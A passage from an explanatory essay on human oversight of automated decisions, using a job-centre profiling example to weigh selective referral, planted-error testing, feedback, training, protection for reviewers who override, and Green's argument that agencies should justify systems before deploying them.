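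People may also prefer to concentrate on some decisions rather than check them all. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or under fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades. The researchers didn't compare how many errors each approach caught.

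The number of cases to send to reviewers depends on how well the system identifies its likely errors, as well as on its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

The weakness is that a system's confidence can't reflect information it doesn't have. It has no field for Marta's job offer, so it could rate her "low" with high confidence and never refer her to anyone. Referral is better suited to the EDPS's example of a welfare system that passes on a case because the applicant's income records conflict with what they declared. To catch errors like the one in Marta's case, the organisation would also have to send advisers a random sample of the confident cases, or let clients ask for a review. It would also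 have to accept that the remaining decisions are solely automated, with the legal consequences that follow.

### Feedback and protection

Advisers seldom learn whether their overrides were right, but security screeners get feedback on at least some of their decisions. The EDPS describes a method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners find out at once whether they spotted them. This planted-error test is in use in real work and also serves as training. Such quick feedback is harder to give advisers, because a jobseeker's prospects become clear only after months, whereas the correct answer for an image of a hidden weapon is clear from the start.

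A job centre could give advisers immediate feedback on test files and a yearly summary of outcomes for real clients. The summary should cover the recommendations advisers accepted as well as those they overrode. It should report rates rather than striking individual cases, because the weaker bail judges overreacted to such cases. Rates still need careful interpretation, because the category a client is assigned to can itself affect how soon they find work.

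Feedback should also go to the people who maintain the system. If thirty advisers in a border town correct the same gap in the register, somebody should fix the register. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which staff look at many cases together and change the system or the way people work with it. When an adviser objects to the weight the system gives to age, only this kind of oversight can help the next 57-year-old payroll clerk.

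Training can also prepare advisers for system errors. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias, and it recommends showing advisers examples of wrong recommendations. Green cites other research in which the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system. These findings are compatible because training can reduce a bias without removing it.

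These measures will have little effect if an override can damage an adviser's career. Protecting honest disagreement lowers the threshold for an override in the blame model described earlier, but not every override should be protected. A sensible rule would protect advisers who recorded their reasons and looked at the available evidence, and let another adviser re-examine the cases of someone who overrides on a whim. The same rule should apply to accepted recommendations, so that a careless acceptance gets no more protection than a careless override. Austria's plan to look for advisers who never changed a result was a step in that direction.

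Advisers who are protected may still not use their freedom for the client. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. If Marta's job centre values quick placements above all, an adviser who feels safe may still give the place on the course to somebody easier to help.

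The evidence for these measures is uneven. Threat Image Projection, written justifications for overrides and, in Fribourg, forecasts made before the recommendation are all in use, but that does not mean they have passed a controlled test in casework. The main experimental evidence for judging first comes from laboratories, and the selective referral figures come from a recalculation. The case for equal justification and for protecting honest disagreement is based mostly on failures in offices that lacked them. An organisation that adopts any of these measures should test reviewers with planted errors before and after the change, and preferably introduce the measure in some offices first.

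### Should the system be there at all?

Green objects to the whole approach of using a reviewer to make a risky system acceptable. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or adopted laws, eight gave policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial types of risk assessment in criminal justice and child protection. He found that the policies relied on people for tasks that most research suggests they can't do reliably, such as correcting a system's errors or balancing its advice against other considerations.

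Green's more serious charge is that human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. A government that would hesitate to let an inaccurate algorithm decide feels safe using it when a person has the last word. If that person can't catch the errors, the algorithm's mistakes still affect the public, and an employee can be blamed for them. In Green's example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

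Green also finds a contradiction in how courts and governments describe the reviewer's role. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a decision, since a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

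He proposes that an agency justify a system before using it. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since better oversight can't make up for a system that violates people's rights. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the system is. A reliable system could largely handle decisions that need little discretion. People would make the decisions that need a lot of it, with help from a system only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

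Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an automated system to work together would need evidence that they can. He suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the professionals who will use the system, then continued monitoring after launch. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

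Marta's job centre could meet part of this standard by running the planted-error test before it buys the tool. If its advisers caught 30% of the errors and overrode 4% of the correct recommendations, the job centre could not honestly promise that they would make a system that is wrong 10% of the time safer. It would have to improve the tool, change the review or keep deciding without it. A public report would also make it harder to blame an adviser later for errors the job centre knew advisers tended to miss.

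This is demanding and expensive. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), tests under the EU's AI Act are likely to range from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments, and an agency under pressure will prefer the checklist. Green's rule would make it harder to choose the checklist. But the rule also has a drawback if the tool is good, because until the agency approves it, advisers will keep making decisions that may be worse and are also untested.

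A stronger reply is that discretion catches errors that no earlier test could foresee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before launch can't identify every way AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) might fail, so people have to supervise them while they work. A profiling tool is much simpler, but it can also fail unexpectedly, as the false zeros in Allegheny County showed. A test of how well staff worked with correctly calculated scores wouldn't have revealed that fault, but staff apparently made up for much of it with what they knew from the calls and original records.

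The reply justifies keeping reviewers who have their own information and the freedom to use it, but not reviewers who see only the score and have seconds to approve it. Green doesn't propose removing people from every decision, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. An agency can test whether its advisers catch the errors it can anticipate, and refuse to launch the system if they don't. It can't test directly for errors it doesn't anticipate, but it can check whether advisers have what the Allegheny staff had. In Marta's job centre, that means a conversation with her and access to the register.
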